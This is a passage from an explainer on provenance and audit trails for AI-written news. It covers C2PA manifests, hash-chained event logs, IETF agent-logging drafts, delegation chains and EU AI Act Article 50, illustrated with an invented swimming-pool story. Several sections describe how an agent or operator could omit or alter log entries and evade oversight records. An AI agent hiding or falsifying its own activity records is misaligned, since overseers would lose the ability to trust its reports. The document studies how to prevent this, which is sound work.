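The values also describe different stages of the work. Prompting happens at the start and validation at the end, so a scheduled article that an editor later approves is both autonomous in origin and validated by a person. The field holds only one value. To record both facts, the site could attach one disclosure to the creation and another to a later edit, but anyone checking the article would then have to find and combine them.

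The guide's sample puts `scientificDomain` next to the group of fields that contains the oversight level, while Google's schema puts it inside that group. A program written for one layout could miss the field in the other.

### Prompts, settings and source files

In C2PA, an ingredient is anything that goes into an item, and the record includes its relationship to the result. An earlier version is `parentOf` the new one, and a picture placed on a page is `componentOf` the page. The relationship `inputTo` marks material that a model or another program used, whether or not any of it is visible in the result.

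A text prompt can be an ingredient. The software stores the prompt's text in the manifest with its hash and the type `c2pa.types.generator.prompt`. It stores settings the same way, under the type `c2pa.types.generator.parameters`. C2PA's example for an image model includes the number of processing steps, 50, and the random seed, a number that helps someone repeat the run. Each input should have its own ingredient, and a reference picture that already has a manifest stays linked to that manifest. If an input has no manifest, checking software records its provenance as unknown, not as an error.

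The example site could list the council report, the prompt and the notes that a model extracted in an intermediate step as ingredients. It could also list its editorial rules if it passes them to the model as text. An ingredient's metadata can include a date and time, so the site could record when it downloaded the report. These records would give an outsider much of the information they would want about instructions and sources.

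However, a manifest lists only the inputs that the operator records, so one that includes the prompt but omits the report can still be valid. C2PA warns that prompts may contain personal information and advises software makers to get the prompt author's consent.

### A manifest for the swimming-pool story

A signed C2PA record is a binary file. C2PA's *Content Credentials JSON (crJSON) File Format Specification* defines a readable view of it for testing and reporting. The invented example below follows that layout but shortens the hashes and labels and leaves out the stored copies of the prompt and the report.

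```json
{
  "claim.v2": {
    "instanceID": "pool-roof-story-version-1",
    "claim_generator_info": { "name": "Example Newsdesk", "version": "4.2" },
    "created_assertions": [
      { "url": "c2pa.hash.data",         "hash": "9f1c…" },
      { "url": "c2pa.actions.v2",        "hash": "51ab…" },
      { "url": "c2pa.ai-disclosure",     "hash": "c07e…" },
      { "url": "c2pa.ingredient.v3",     "hash": "7d32…" },
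      { "url": "c2pa.ingredient.v3__1",  "hash": "a846…" }
    ],
    "gathered_assertions": []
  },
  "assertions": {
    "c2pa.hash.data": { "alg": "sha256", "hash": "e3d0…" },
    "c2pa.actions.v2": {
      "actions": [{
        "action": "c2pa.created",
        "when": "2026-12-01T02:16:00Z",
        "softwareAgent": { "name": "Example Newsdesk", "version": "4.2" },
        "digitalSourceType": "trainedAlgorithmicMedia",
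        "parameters": { "relatedAssertions": ["c2pa.ai-disclosure"] }
      }]
    },
    "c2pa.ai-disclosure": {
      "modelType": "c2pa.types.model.huggingface.transformers",
      "modelName": "Example Language Model 5.1",
      "modelIdentifier": "urn:example:language-model-5.1",
      "contentProfile": { "humanOversightLevel": "fully_autonomous" }
    },
    "c2pa.ingredient.v3": {
      "dc:title": "Article prompt",
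      "relationship": "inputTo",
      "dataTypes": [{ "type": "c2pa.types.generator.prompt" }]
    },
    "c2pa.ingredient.v3__1": {
      "dc:title": "Committee report on pool repairs",
      "relationship": "inputTo",
      "metadata": { "dateTime": "2026-12-01T02:14:00Z" }
    }
  },
  "signature": {
    "algorithm": "ES256",
    "certificateInfo": { "subject": { "O": "Example Software Ltd" } },
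    "timestampInfo": { "timestamp": "2026-12-01T02:16:04Z" }
  }
}
```

`e3d0…` is the hash of the article, and `9f1c…` is the hash of the assertion that contains `e3d0…`. The signature covers the claim at the top and, through the listed hashes, everything below it.

| Question | What this manifest answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Who initiated the item? | Which software created it, and when | Who set the nightly schedule, and whether that person's authorisation still applies |
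| Which model? | Name and version of the model that wrote the article | Its settings, and the program that checked names and figures |
| Which instructions and sources? | The prompt and the council report for this run | Who wrote or last changed the standing instructions, and any inputs that the site did not list |
| What review? | The operator's statement that the process was fully autonomous | The result of the automated check; for a reviewed article, who read it, when, which version, and what they decided |

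Even this fairly detailed manifest doesn't name a person. If an editor had read the story and approved it without changes, the manifest might differ only in the value `human_validated`. The actions in C2PA's guide describe making or changing an item, so none of them would record that the editor read it.

The site could fill the gaps with custom assertions, which C2PA lets anyone define. It might create one for the schedule and another for the reviewer's name and decision. Both would have the same protection against tampering as the standard fields, but other people's software might not be able to interpret them. The rules for the readable view allow a program to show a custom assertion as an empty object, so the syndication partner could see that the site had attached a review record but not what it contained.

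### What a valid signature proves

Anyone can generate a key and sign a manifest, so checking software also compares the signer's certificate with a trust list. In a sample report that C2PA publishes, the signature is valid and every hash matches, but the results include the failure `signingCredential.untrusted`. This means nobody has altered the record since it was signed, but the signer's certificate failed the trust check.

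C2PA's own trust list contains certificate authorities that issue certificates to makers of hardware and software. C2PA can accredit a maker's product through its conformance programme, which it launched in late 2025 according to C2PA (2026). The programme aims to make products create, read and validate manifests consistently, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* points to a public directory of conforming products. Because the programme checks only software, an operator could still set up a conforming product to sign the value `human_validated` on an article that nobody had read.

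The certificate may not name the operator. In the example, the signer is Example Software Ltd, which makes the publishing program and has not seen the swimming-pool story. A partner who wants the certificate to name the news site itself can use a different list of trusted certificates, because C2PA allows checkers to use the IPTC's list or compile their own. The partner could add the site's certificate to its own list after confirming by telephone that the key was genuine.

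C2PA attributes the assertions listed under a claim's `created_assertions` to the signer, but not those under `gathered_assertions`, which the software collected from elsewhere. Both lists have the same protection against later changes. If the oversight level appeared only in the gathered list, a valid signature would show that nobody had altered it since signing, but not that the signer vouched for it.

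A trusted and valid manifest therefore shows that a particular key holder signed the record, that the record is unchanged, and that it belongs to this content. Like the ProofPress seal, it does not show whether the article is true. C2PA also states that it does not judge whether the provenance data is true.

Critics doubt that the standard does even this reliably. Based on a technical study of the specifications, Golaszewski and ten co-authors (2026) conclude in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for high-stakes uses, including journalism and legal evidence. The dispute is partly about how well manifests resist forgery and removal.

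A missing manifest proves even less, because signing is voluntary. C2PA's explainer addresses whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials, and its answer begins with "Maybe". C2PA does not want unsigned media to become second-class. The operator of MJ Rathbun could have published without a manifest and not stood out, because millions of ordinary bloggers do the same.

### Naming a person or an organisation

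C2PA leaves the identity of people and organisations out of its core specification to protect privacy. For example, a human rights worker who films police violence may need to prove that the footage is unaltered without revealing their identity. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* cautions that companies could build products that override some of the standard's privacy guidance, so this omission does not guarantee anonymity.

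Publishers who want to be named can use an extension, the Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* (2024), which lets a person or organisation document their role in an item with their own signature. The group approved the first version in September 2024. In the group's April 2024 draft, the named party's credential holder signs a list of chosen assertions and their hashes. The software then adds the list and signature to the manifest as an assertion called `cawg.identity` and signs the claim as usual. The manifest then has two independent signatures, one from the software's maker and one on behalf of the named party.

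Several people can sign different parts of a record. In one of the group's examples, a photojournalist, Alice, signs her picture and her edits, and her editor, Bob, signs his. For the swimming-pool story, the news company could sign the created action and the AI disclosure. A known company would then be vouching for the statement that the process was fully autonomous, which would fill the most obvious gap in the worked manifest. If an editor had approved the article, she could sign the assertion that contains its hash, which would tie her approval to that version.

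The Creator Assertions Working Group says readers should generally take such a signature as a sign that the named party authorised the item or took part in making it. The signature does not establish ownership. It also does not show how carefully anyone read the text, since an editor could set her software to sign every article automatically. The credential holder may also be someone other than the named party, such as a service that manages keys for a newspaper. An outsider would still need to find out who could use the key when the item was signed.

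### Web pages and plain text

Plain text has no space for an embedded manifest, unlike a JPEG file. C2PA extended its manifests to plain-text documents in version 2.3. Version 2.4 has three methods for text, which Encypher, a software company that sells signing services, describes in *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*.

- **Web pages:** the page's header contains the manifest itself or, preferably, a link to it.
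- **Structured text:** the manifest, or its address, sits between two marker lines inside a comment or an introductory block. This suits source code and formats such as Markdown.
- **Plain text:** software turns the manifest into invisible characters and adds them to the end of the visible words.

The example site publishes web pages, so it would normally use the header. Embedding a manifest in a page changes the page and therefore its hash, so the software leaves the manifest out of the hash calculation and records which bytes it skipped. The hash covers all the rest of the page's code. If the site inserts a different advertisement into that code for each visitor, the hash will no longer match even though the article is unchanged, so the site would have to sign a stable version of the page.

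The plain-text method uses variation selectors, Unicode characters that normally adjust the appearance of the character before them. There are 256 of them, one for each possible value of a byte, so software can write any file as a row of invisible characters. A manifest of 6,000 bytes would add about 6,000 invisible characters to the swimming-pool story's 3,100 visible ones. To check the text, software removes the invisible characters, converts the rest to a standard form in which an accented letter always has the same encoding, and computes the hash. According to *c2pa_unstructured_text*, a programming library for this method, the specification reserves it for cases where no other method is feasible.

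Text-encoding specialists Constable and Hadley (2026) object to the plain-text method. In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, they told the committee that maintains Unicode that the method uses valid characters in a way that breaks the standard's rules for variation selectors. Their note concerned version 2.3 of the C2PA specification, but version 2.4 uses the same characters. They conceded that the design is unlikely to disrupt text search or display, which had been problems with earlier proposals for invisible control characters.

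Plain text has no separate compartment for metadata, and in that sense the EU's code of practice on AI-generated content is correct that free-form text cannot carry it. But C2PA's method makes the metadata part of the text, so the code's statement is too broad if it means that no technique exists. Constable and Hadley thought the EU AI Act might be one reason C2PA was in a hurry. They expected Unicode specialists to read the Act's marking duty as covering structured formats such as PDF and web pages, but thought EU officials might want metadata even in a simple text file. They reported that Microsoft would argue for excluding plain text.

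For the example site, how the manifest is attached to text matters mainly when an article leaves its web page. If the syndication partner receives the swimming-pool story as bare text, the site has to either embed the manifest in the text as invisible characters, which the partner's software may not check for, or send it as a separate file.

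## What should the operator log, and how can the log be tied to a responsible person?

A C2PA manifest accompanies a published article, so drafts that the site never publishes have none. Suppose that on the night of the swimming-pool story the example site's software drafted 412 articles and its checking program blocked 12 of them for getting names wrong. The manifests of the other 400 would not show that the blocked drafts existed. An auditor would want to know about those drafts, because the model has probably made similar errors that the checking program missed.

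A manifest also leaves out much of the history of the articles that did appear. It does not normally list a rejected draft, a web search whose results the model ignored, or the employee who loosened the standing instructions last month. If the site withdraws an article and deletes the page, an embedded manifest disappears with it. The operator therefore needs a separate event log, and its software should add an entry each time something happens, even if no article results.

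### An event log for one article

The invented log below follows the version of the story in which the site first published the wrong figure, €400,000, and corrected it at noon.

| Time | Event | What the entry records |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | The schedule starts the nightly run | Version of the rule, who authorised it, when the authorisation ends |
| 02:14 | A program downloads the committee report | Address and hash of the report |
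| 02:15 | The model writes a draft | Versions of the model and prompt, hashes of the inputs and the draft |
| 02:15 | The checking program rejects the draft | The misspelt name that caused the rejection |
| 02:16 | The model writes a second draft | Versions and hashes, as for the rejected draft |
| 02:16 | The checking program passes the second draft and misses the wrong figure | Version of the checking program, result, hash of the draft |
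| 02:16 | The software skips human review | An explicit "none", and the rule that allowed it |
| 02:16 | The site publishes the article | Address, version number and hash |
| 09:00 | The syndication partner takes a copy | Recipient and version |
| 11:20 | A councillor complains | Reference number of the complaint |
| 12:00 | An editor corrects the figure | The editor, the reason, the old and new hashes |
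| 12:05 | The site alerts the partner | Recipient, and the version to replace |

The site's engineers would probably learn most from the log entry for the check that passed. It identifies the version of the checking program that missed the incorrect figure, so they can look for other articles that version approved.

Some events are not specific to one article. The model provider may replace a model, or an engineer may turn off the figure check on Tuesday and restore it on Thursday. Wednesday's articles would then lack a check result, and only a log entry for the change would show who was responsible.

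The timing of each entry also matters. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format in which every entry records whether the software wrote it before, during or after the action. An entry written before publication can show that the software checked its permission first, while one written afterwards can only record what happened. The March 2026 version of the format had no such field, so an operator could follow it fully without showing that any check had preceded the action.

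Storage costs are not a good reason to go without a log. Sharif estimates that an entry with optional fields takes 800 to 2,000 bytes. With about ten entries per article, the example site would write 4,000 entries a day, or less than three gigabytes a year. That total excludes the raw prompts, sources and outputs, because Sharif's format stores only their hashes to protect privacy. The site has to keep the texts somewhere else, since nobody can recover them from the hashes.

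### A chain of three entries

Anyone with sufficient access to the server can edit an ordinary log. The hash chain that Ojewale and colleagues recommend makes such edits visible. Sharif gives a formula for the hash of the previous entry, which each entry stores:

prev_hash(N) = hex(SHA-256(JCS(record(N − 1))))

JCS is a standard way of arranging an entry's fields, so that any two computers start from exactly the same bytes, and "hex" means writing the hash as text. Three entries from the night of the swimming-pool story might look like this, with invented and shortened hashes:

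| Entry | Content | Stored hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Automated check: passed | none | `6a41…` |
| 2 | Human review: none | `6a41…` | `c93e…` |
| 3 | Article published | `c93e…` | `1f70…` |

After the councillor complains, someone at the site changes entry 2 to "Human review: approved". The hash of entry 2 is now `58bd…`, but entry 3 still contains the old hash, `c93e…`. Anyone who recalculates the hashes will find that the chain breaks at entry 3. The forger can replace the stored hash in entry 3, but this changes the hash of entry 3, so entry 4 no longer matches, and the forger has to rewrite every later entry to hide the edit.

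The last entry has no such protection, because no later entry contains its hash. Someone could change it, or delete entries from the end, and the chain would still pass the test. Sharif partly addresses this with a closing entry for each run that contains the number of entries and a combined hash of the earlier ones. If the closing entry is missing, an auditor should ask why.

### What the chain cannot show

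A hash chain protects a log from outsiders and from employees with limited access much better than from its owner, who can rewrite the whole chain. Sharif estimates that processing and signing an entry takes about two milliseconds. At that rate, an operator with its own signing key could rewrite a full year of the example site's log, about 1.46 million entries, in less than 50 minutes.

A trusted timestamp makes rewriting the log undetected much harder. At the end of each night's run, the site can have an outside service timestamp the hash of the latest entry. If the site later rewrites that night's entries, the final hash will no longer match the timestamped one. Entries have no outside protection until the next timestamp, so a site that timestamps its log only at midnight could still change an entry from 02:16 when a councillor complains at 11:20.

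But a timestamp doesn't show that the operator kept only one log. A dishonest operator could keep one log that records no review and another that records an editor's approval, timestamp both every night, and later produce whichever suited it.

A transparency service can expose this trick. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published a design for one in June 2026. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that checks the signature on a statement, applies its published admission rules, adds the statement to a list that nobody can edit or reorder, and returns a signed receipt. Anyone with access to the service can read everything an organisation has registered, so if the operator registered both logs under its own name, the contradiction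 would be visible. The statement can be a hash, so the service need not see the log's contents.

The receipt can be short even when the list is long. In a common design, the service hashes the statements in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash covers the whole list. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, a receipt needs only three other hashes to prove that a statement belongs to a list of eight. Doubling the list adds one hash to the receipt. If the example site registered a year's 146,000 articles in its own list, a receipt would need at most 18 hashes.

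Birkholz and colleagues state that registration proves only that the issuer made the statement, so a receipt, like a signature, does not show that an entry is true. Issuers can also register some statements and withhold others. Birkholz and colleagues therefore advise readers not to accept a statement without a receipt from a service they trust. This advice gives the site a reason to register records it wants others to believe, but no reason to register records it does not want examined.

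Numbering the entries helps to reveal deletions. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) numbers records in sequence, so deleting record 42 leaves a gap. An event that the software never logged leaves no gap, and an auditor can find it only by comparing the log with something outside it. If the website has 400 new articles and the log has 399 publication entries, one entry is missing. Blocked drafts leave no trace on the website, but the model provider may have charged for them. If the provider billed for 412 drafts and the log lists 400, the auditor has a reason to ask about the other 12.

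### The 2026 drafts

Many proposals would standardise such logs for AI agents, but the IETF had adopted none of those discussed below by late November 2026. At that time, the page for the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* working group, which produced the transparency-service standard, listed 39 related documents from outside the group's own programme. More than a dozen concerned records of what AI agents do. These were individual drafts, which people can post without the IETF's endorsement and which lapse after six months unless renewed. The group's own four documents cover how statements and receipts work in general. Sharif's draft has "Standards Track" in its header, but that is only the status its author hopes for.

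Two more drafts matter for publishers. *A SCITT Profile for EU AI Act Article 50 Transparency Receipts* (Dawkins, 2026), which was due to expire on 25 November 2026, proposes receipts specifically for AI-generated content. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes how logs from several organisations could fit together and leaves the exact format for later work.

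| Draft | What gets a record | Main required contents | Signature | Receipt from a transparency service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharif | Tool calls and responses, decisions, delegations, escalations, errors, starts and stops | Time, agent and its version, action, outcome, hash of the previous entry | Optional | Not required |
| Emirdag | Each action with significant consequences | Operator, agent and model versions, hashes of input and outcome, tool calls | By the operator | From an independent custodian |
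| Dawkins | Each AI-generated item and each human review | For an item: AI system, legal identity of the deployer, hash | By the deployer | Required |
| Kühlewind and Birkholz | Instructions and approvals, actions, delegations, changes of permission | Provisional | By an independent auditing service | Optional in general, but expected for consequential actions |

Sharif's format comes closest to the step-by-step log that the example site needs, because a rejected draft would get its own entry. But the format's model field is optional, so a log could meet every requirement and still omit the model, which is needed to answer one of the four basic questions.

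Emirdag requires the model's name and version, but only for "material" actions. The draft's list of standard actions includes payments, trades and credit decisions, but not publishing. The draft also encourages operators to include any autonomous action with consequences that outsiders can observe, which would cover the published swimming-pool story. A story blocked before publication has no such consequences, so it might leave no record.

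Dawkins designed the receipts for publishers, but each one describes a generated item and doesn't cover the steps that led to it. A review receipt can prove cryptographically only that the publisher claimed a human reviewed the text, because the publisher issues the receipt itself. The draft's claim to offer cryptographic proof of the review is therefore too strong. None of the four drafts has a dedicated field for the version of a prompt or the person who last changed it, so the site would have to add these fields whichever format it chose.

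The drafts also disagree about who should write and sign the entries. An agent's own log is weak evidence because, as Sharif points out, the agent could omit or alter entries without anyone outside noticing. Sharif would let agents with little or no verified identity keep their own records, but recommends an independent recorder for the rest. This could be a gateway, a program that logs each of the agent's requests before passing it on. Hood (2026) goes further and has the platform that runs the log sign every entry, so the agent never holds the signing key.

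A separate program can stop a faulty agent from hiding its errors, but a news company that owns the gateway has the same reasons to hide them whichever of its programs writes the log. Sharif's argument that an independent recorder has no incentive to leave anything out is too generous in that case. Emirdag addresses this conflict of interest more directly by requiring a custodian with no financial or operational interest in what the agent does.

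In Kühlewind and Birkholz's design, several parties keep records. The system through which a person gives instructions records those instructions, the agent records its decisions, and each outside service records the requests it receives. A shared identifier links the records. The MJ Rathbun case shows why the outside service's records matter, since GitHub's timestamps were more reliable than anything the operator said. Kühlewind and Birkholz concede that the design fails if a service refuses to record what happened, or if the operators of all the systems collude. The design would work poorly for the example site if the company itself ran the agents, the publishing system and the log.

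### When several agents work on one article

A log becomes harder to interpret when agents pass work to each other. Suppose one agent takes notes on the committee report, another finds last year's coverage of the pool, and a third writes the article from both. If last year's coverage mentions an estimate of €400,000, the wrong figure in the article could have come from there or from a mistake in the notes. The log shows only what reached the writing agent, so a reader could not tell from it which happened.

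Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, separate what influenced an output from what supports it. They represent a run as a graph of documents, messages and actions, with labelled links showing how they are related. A smaller graph derived from it keeps the links that concern evidence. If content passed from last year's coverage to the new article but nobody recorded that it supports the figure, the smaller graph contains only a "candidate" link. An editor investigating the error would know that the old estimate was a possible source but did not justify the new figure.

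Few existing systems could supply such a record in a form an outsider could trust. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works on tracing agents and found that few reported traces that expose tampering. None of the benchmarks in their catalogue tested the complete chain from sources to result. They found these works by following citations from 15 starting works, so they could have missed some systems. They list tracing across several agents as an open problem.

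Two research projects try to recover the history from the content when the logs have disappeared. In *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026), each agent has a secret key that slightly shifts its choice of words. Software later moves a window along the finished text, scores each stretch against every key, looks for points where the best match changes, and assigns each resulting segment to an agent. The study reports strong results even with agents' names removed and some text redacted. *The Chronicles of Foundation AI for Forensics of Multi-Agent Provenance* (Chang and Echizen, 2025) proposes a signed, time-stamped history that the system updates at each step and ties to the content during generation.

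Both methods need the operator's cooperation before the agents write anything, so they don't work against someone who wants to stay hidden. The word-choice method also cannot identify an agent that contributed no words. In the swimming-pool story, it might separate the note-taker's sentences from the writer's, but it would not identify the checking program that failed to catch the wrong figure.

### From a person to a post

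A log can show what an agent did only if the agent has a stable identity. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes identifiers for individual instances of an AI system, such as a single chat session. Each identifier would link to information about the instance, which could help an investigator find out whom to contact after an incident. On the example site, an identifier could distinguish the agent that wrote the swimming-pool story from hundreds of others running the same model. But an identifier alone does not show that anyone authorised the agent or name its principal (the person or organisation it acts for), which the EU expects agents to do.

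In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), South and colleagues extend OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, standards that let people sign in to a service and give an app limited access without handing over a password. Under their proposal, one credential identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a delegation credential connects the two and limits what the agent may do. In February 2026 NIST published a concept paper on how organisations could apply existing identity and authorisation standards to AI agents.

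Kühlewind and Birkholz extend the idea to agents that start other agents, which they call sub-agents. A delegation record names who gave the authority, who received it, what it covers and when it ends. A sub-agent receives narrower permissions than the agent that started it, and nobody may remove or reorder the earlier names in the chain. Applied to the example site, the chain could look like this:

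1. On 1 October, the head of news approves the nightly schedule. The record lets a coordinating agent publish council reports until 31 December.
2. At 02:00 on 1 December, the coordinating agent starts two sub-agents. It allows one to write drafts, and the other to publish in the council section until 06:00.
3. At 02:16, the publishing sub-agent sends the swimming-pool story to the site's publishing system. The system checks the permission and records the chain: head of news, coordinating agent, publishing sub-agent.
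4. The system publishes the story and adds its address and hash to the log.

If the site gave the syndication partner access to the records, the partner could hash its copy, find the matching publication entry, and trace the permissions back to the approval on 1 October. It would check the signature and the limits at each step. A crime report published by the sub-agent would be unauthorised even if every signature were valid, because the permission covered only council reports.

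The checks on 1 December would also succeed if the head of news had left on 15 November and nobody had withdrawn her approval. Kühlewind and Birkholz want a separate record for each change of permission, including its withdrawal or expiry, so that an auditor can work out which permissions were in force at any moment. The site would have to withdraw permissions routinely when someone leaves.

The drafts differ in how far back towards a person the chain must go. Emirdag's lowest level of identity requires only an agent, an operator and a registered signing key. The highest also requires at least one checkable credential for the authority the principal gave the agent. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts*, another individual draft submitted to the IETF, would require each receipt to show which principal the agent acted for and under which policy.

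Even then, the principal may be a company. Dawkins requires a legal identifier for the deployer, bans personal names, and identifies reviewers only by role, such as "senior editor". Sharif likewise prefers a role or pseudonym for anyone who overrides an agent. There are good privacy reasons for this, but the log of the swimming-pool story might then lead only to "head of news". To find out who held that role on 1 December, a court or regulator would need the company's staff records. The site should therefore keep a dated list of who held each role and who could use each account, and protect it in the same way as the log.

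If three editors share a login, the chain will lead only to the login, not to the editor who used it. An operator can also avoid the system altogether by letting an agent use an ordinary personal account. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest adding a field to agents' credentials to distinguish agents from software operated by people, but GitHub could have read such a field on MJ Rathbun's account only if the operator had chosen to supply it.

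## What does the EU AI Act require for automatically published content?

Article 50 of the AI Act makes some disclosures compulsory in the European Union, whereas operators can choose whether to sign manifests or keep an event log. Three of the article's duties are relevant to a publishing pipeline.

| Duty | Who bears it | When it arises | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 50(1): tell people that they are dealing with AI | Provider | The system interacts directly with people, and this is not obvious to them | 2 August 2026 |
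| Article 50(2): mark output so that software can detect its AI origin | Provider | The system generates text, images, audio or video, or substantially alters them | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Article 50(4): label content for the people who see or hear it | Deployer | The content is a deep fake, or text that informs the public on a matter of public interest | 2 August 2026 |

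Deployers need not label text that has had proper human review or editorial control, provided that someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

The December date applies only to the marking duty, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), although the Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page describes the transition loosely enough to suggest that it covers labels too. A site that used an older system therefore had to label its articles from August. It did not have to label articles it had already published, but an article that it generated in July and published in August needed a label.

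The guidelines are the most complete official interpretation of Article 50, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means. In July the European Commission (2026) approved only the content of a draft, because it still had to translate the text. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) page now describes the guidelines as adopted and offers them in 23 languages. The page was last updated on 5 November, which is consistent with formal adoption around then, but the only date it gives for the guidelines is 20 July.

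### Who is a provider and who is a deployer?

A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and offers it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. The European Commission interprets "authority" as responsibility for deciding whether and how to use the system, which does not require technical control. An editor who ran a local paper in the EU on another company's software, as Daily News editors do in the United States, could therefore be a deployer without being able to change the code. Employees who follow their employer's instructions are not separate deployers, so the example site's two editors don't personally bear the labelling duty.

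A company can be both provider and deployer. The example site runs its own software around a model it buys from another company. Article 50 applies to AI systems and does not explicitly apply to general-purpose models, so the site has arguably built a system for its own use and become a provider with a marking duty. If it used a finished writing tool instead, it would be only a deployer. The site may rely on a watermark that the model's developer adds, but it would still have to show that the watermark meets the legal standard.

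The Act also applies to some organisations outside the EU. A foreign deployer has to label content if it foresees that people in the EU will use the content, and the Commission gives posting a deep fake on the open internet as an example. The rule is less clear for text. Anyone in Europe can open the Tucson Daily Brief, but its editor writes for people in Arizona and could argue that Europeans read it only by accident.

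### The code of practice: marking

Article 50(2) requires marking and detection to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible, but it does not specify a technique. Six independent experts appointed by the Commission's AI Office wrote a voluntary code to fill this gap, and the Commission published it on 10 June 2026. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that the Commission and the member states' AI Board concluded that no single technique yet meets all four requirements, so the code combines two.

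Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* requires providers that sign it to add digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark to images, audio, video and text in structured files. Free-form text needs only the watermark because it has no file structure to hold metadata. Providers can omit the watermark if the free-form text is shorter than 200 tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

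By the common rule of thumb of four characters per token, the swimming-pool story's 3,100 characters are about 775 tokens, so a signatory would have to watermark it. A 280-character social media post promoting the story would be about 70 tokens and could be published without any marking.

The story itself fits both of the code's categories of text. The glossary classes HTML files (the files used to build web pages) as structured text, but text shown on a website as free-form text. The metadata measure may resolve this, since it applies to content that a system generates or exports in a format that supports metadata. On that reading, a developer whose model returns bare text would add only a watermark, while the provider of a system that produces finished web pages would also add signed metadata. If the example site is a provider and signs the code, it would probably need both the watermark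 and the metadata.

Signatories must also offer a way to detect the marks, normally free of charge. But they may restrict detection of watermarks in free-form text to verified experts, because the results can be unreliable. A journalist or fact-checker could then test the swimming-pool story, but the councillor who complained about it might have to ask one of them for help. Anyone with access can download a signed result with a hash of the tested content and the time of the test, which the councillor could attach to a complaint.

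Signatories to the code have until 2 February 2027 to make their detection tools work with one another. Until then, someone who does not know which company's model wrote a text may have to try several tools.

### The code of practice: labels and signatories

Deployers who sign the code must use a label whose main element is the capital letters "AI". On text, the label can go above the article, near the headline or in a notice at the beginning. Deployers can design their own label or use a free EU icon, which comes in three versions: "AI generated", "AI modified" and a basic "AI" to which they can add their own wording. In tests with users in several member states, the versions with an explanatory word were clearer and easier to notice, according to Bontcheva and colleagues.

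The icon shows readers that AI wrote or changed a text, but not which model was used or who started it. The code encourages signatories to give more detail about AI edits in a second layer, such as a panel that opens when a reader clicks the icon. A task force is to work on adding provenance data to this layer.

By the end of July 2026, about 190 organisations had signed the code, according to the European Commission, and about half of them were small and recent companies. CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among those that signed the part for providers. The Italian outlet Redazione Zero uses models from two of these companies.

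In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Massin (2026) connects Google's decision with its existing work on C2PA and on SynthID, its own watermark. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Anthropic had set out how it would mark Claude's text by late August. Experts rejected some people's claim that watermarking makes AI writing worse.

Signing the code adds no legal duties, and companies can comply in other ways. The main advantage of signing is more predictable supervision. If the Commission has assessed the code as adequate, authorities will focus on whether signatories have kept their commitments. The Commission expects companies that don't sign to explain their own methods, for example by comparing them with the code's measures, and to answer more questions.

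### What the marking can leave out

The code separates what signatories "will" do from what it encourages or allows. Most of the information an auditor would want is only encouraged or allowed.

| Information | Status for a provider that signs the code |
|---|---|
| Whether AI generated or altered the content | Mandatory where the format supports metadata |
| A digital signature and timestamp on that statement | Mandatory there too, the timestamp only where the system has access to the time |
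| Name of the AI system, name of its provider, time of generation | Encouraged |
| Type of change, such as removing an object from a picture | Encouraged |
| Identifier and version of the underlying model | Allowed |
| A searchable log of outputs | Allowed |
| A record of prompts | No general commitment |

A signed, timestamped statement that AI generated the item could therefore satisfy the metadata measure without settling any of the four questions that an audit trail should settle. The example C2PA manifest for the swimming-pool story goes well beyond what the code requires. The Commission's guidelines also don't require providers to keep a full record of a file's origin and changes.

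The code also uses "logging" more narrowly than an auditor would, to mean storing a verbatim copy of each output so that the provider can later check whether its system produced a given text. Bontcheva and colleagues limit any such log to outputs and add that the measure creates no general commitment to "log, monitor, or retain prompts". The provider must let users control what it stores and for how long, and must delete logged output once it has served its purpose. These limits are sensible for privacy and for journalism, since a reporter's prompt could reveal a confidential source. However, an investigator cannot count on the model's developer to have kept the prompts behind an article, so the operator has to keep them.

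The AI Act's logging rules apply to what it calls high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses whether people can repay a loan. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically, and Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment to the Act, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws.

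Even after those dates, the logging duties will not normally apply to publishing, because writing news is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. But the list includes systems intended to influence elections or how people vote, so a pipeline built to sway voters might qualify. The site's council reports would not qualify, even if one happened to change a reader's vote.

### Agents, and the people they act for

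The Commission interprets Article 50(1) as requiring more from AI agents than from ordinary chatbots. In paragraph 31 of the guidelines, it states that providers must design agents to disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting. It reasons that people need to know who delegated authority to an agent and who is accountable for its actions. Providers often cannot predict whom an agent will interact with, so they should build in the disclosure for every situation where contact with a person is reasonably likely. The Commission suggests that the EU's digital identity wallets could hold verifiable proof of an agent's identity and permissions.

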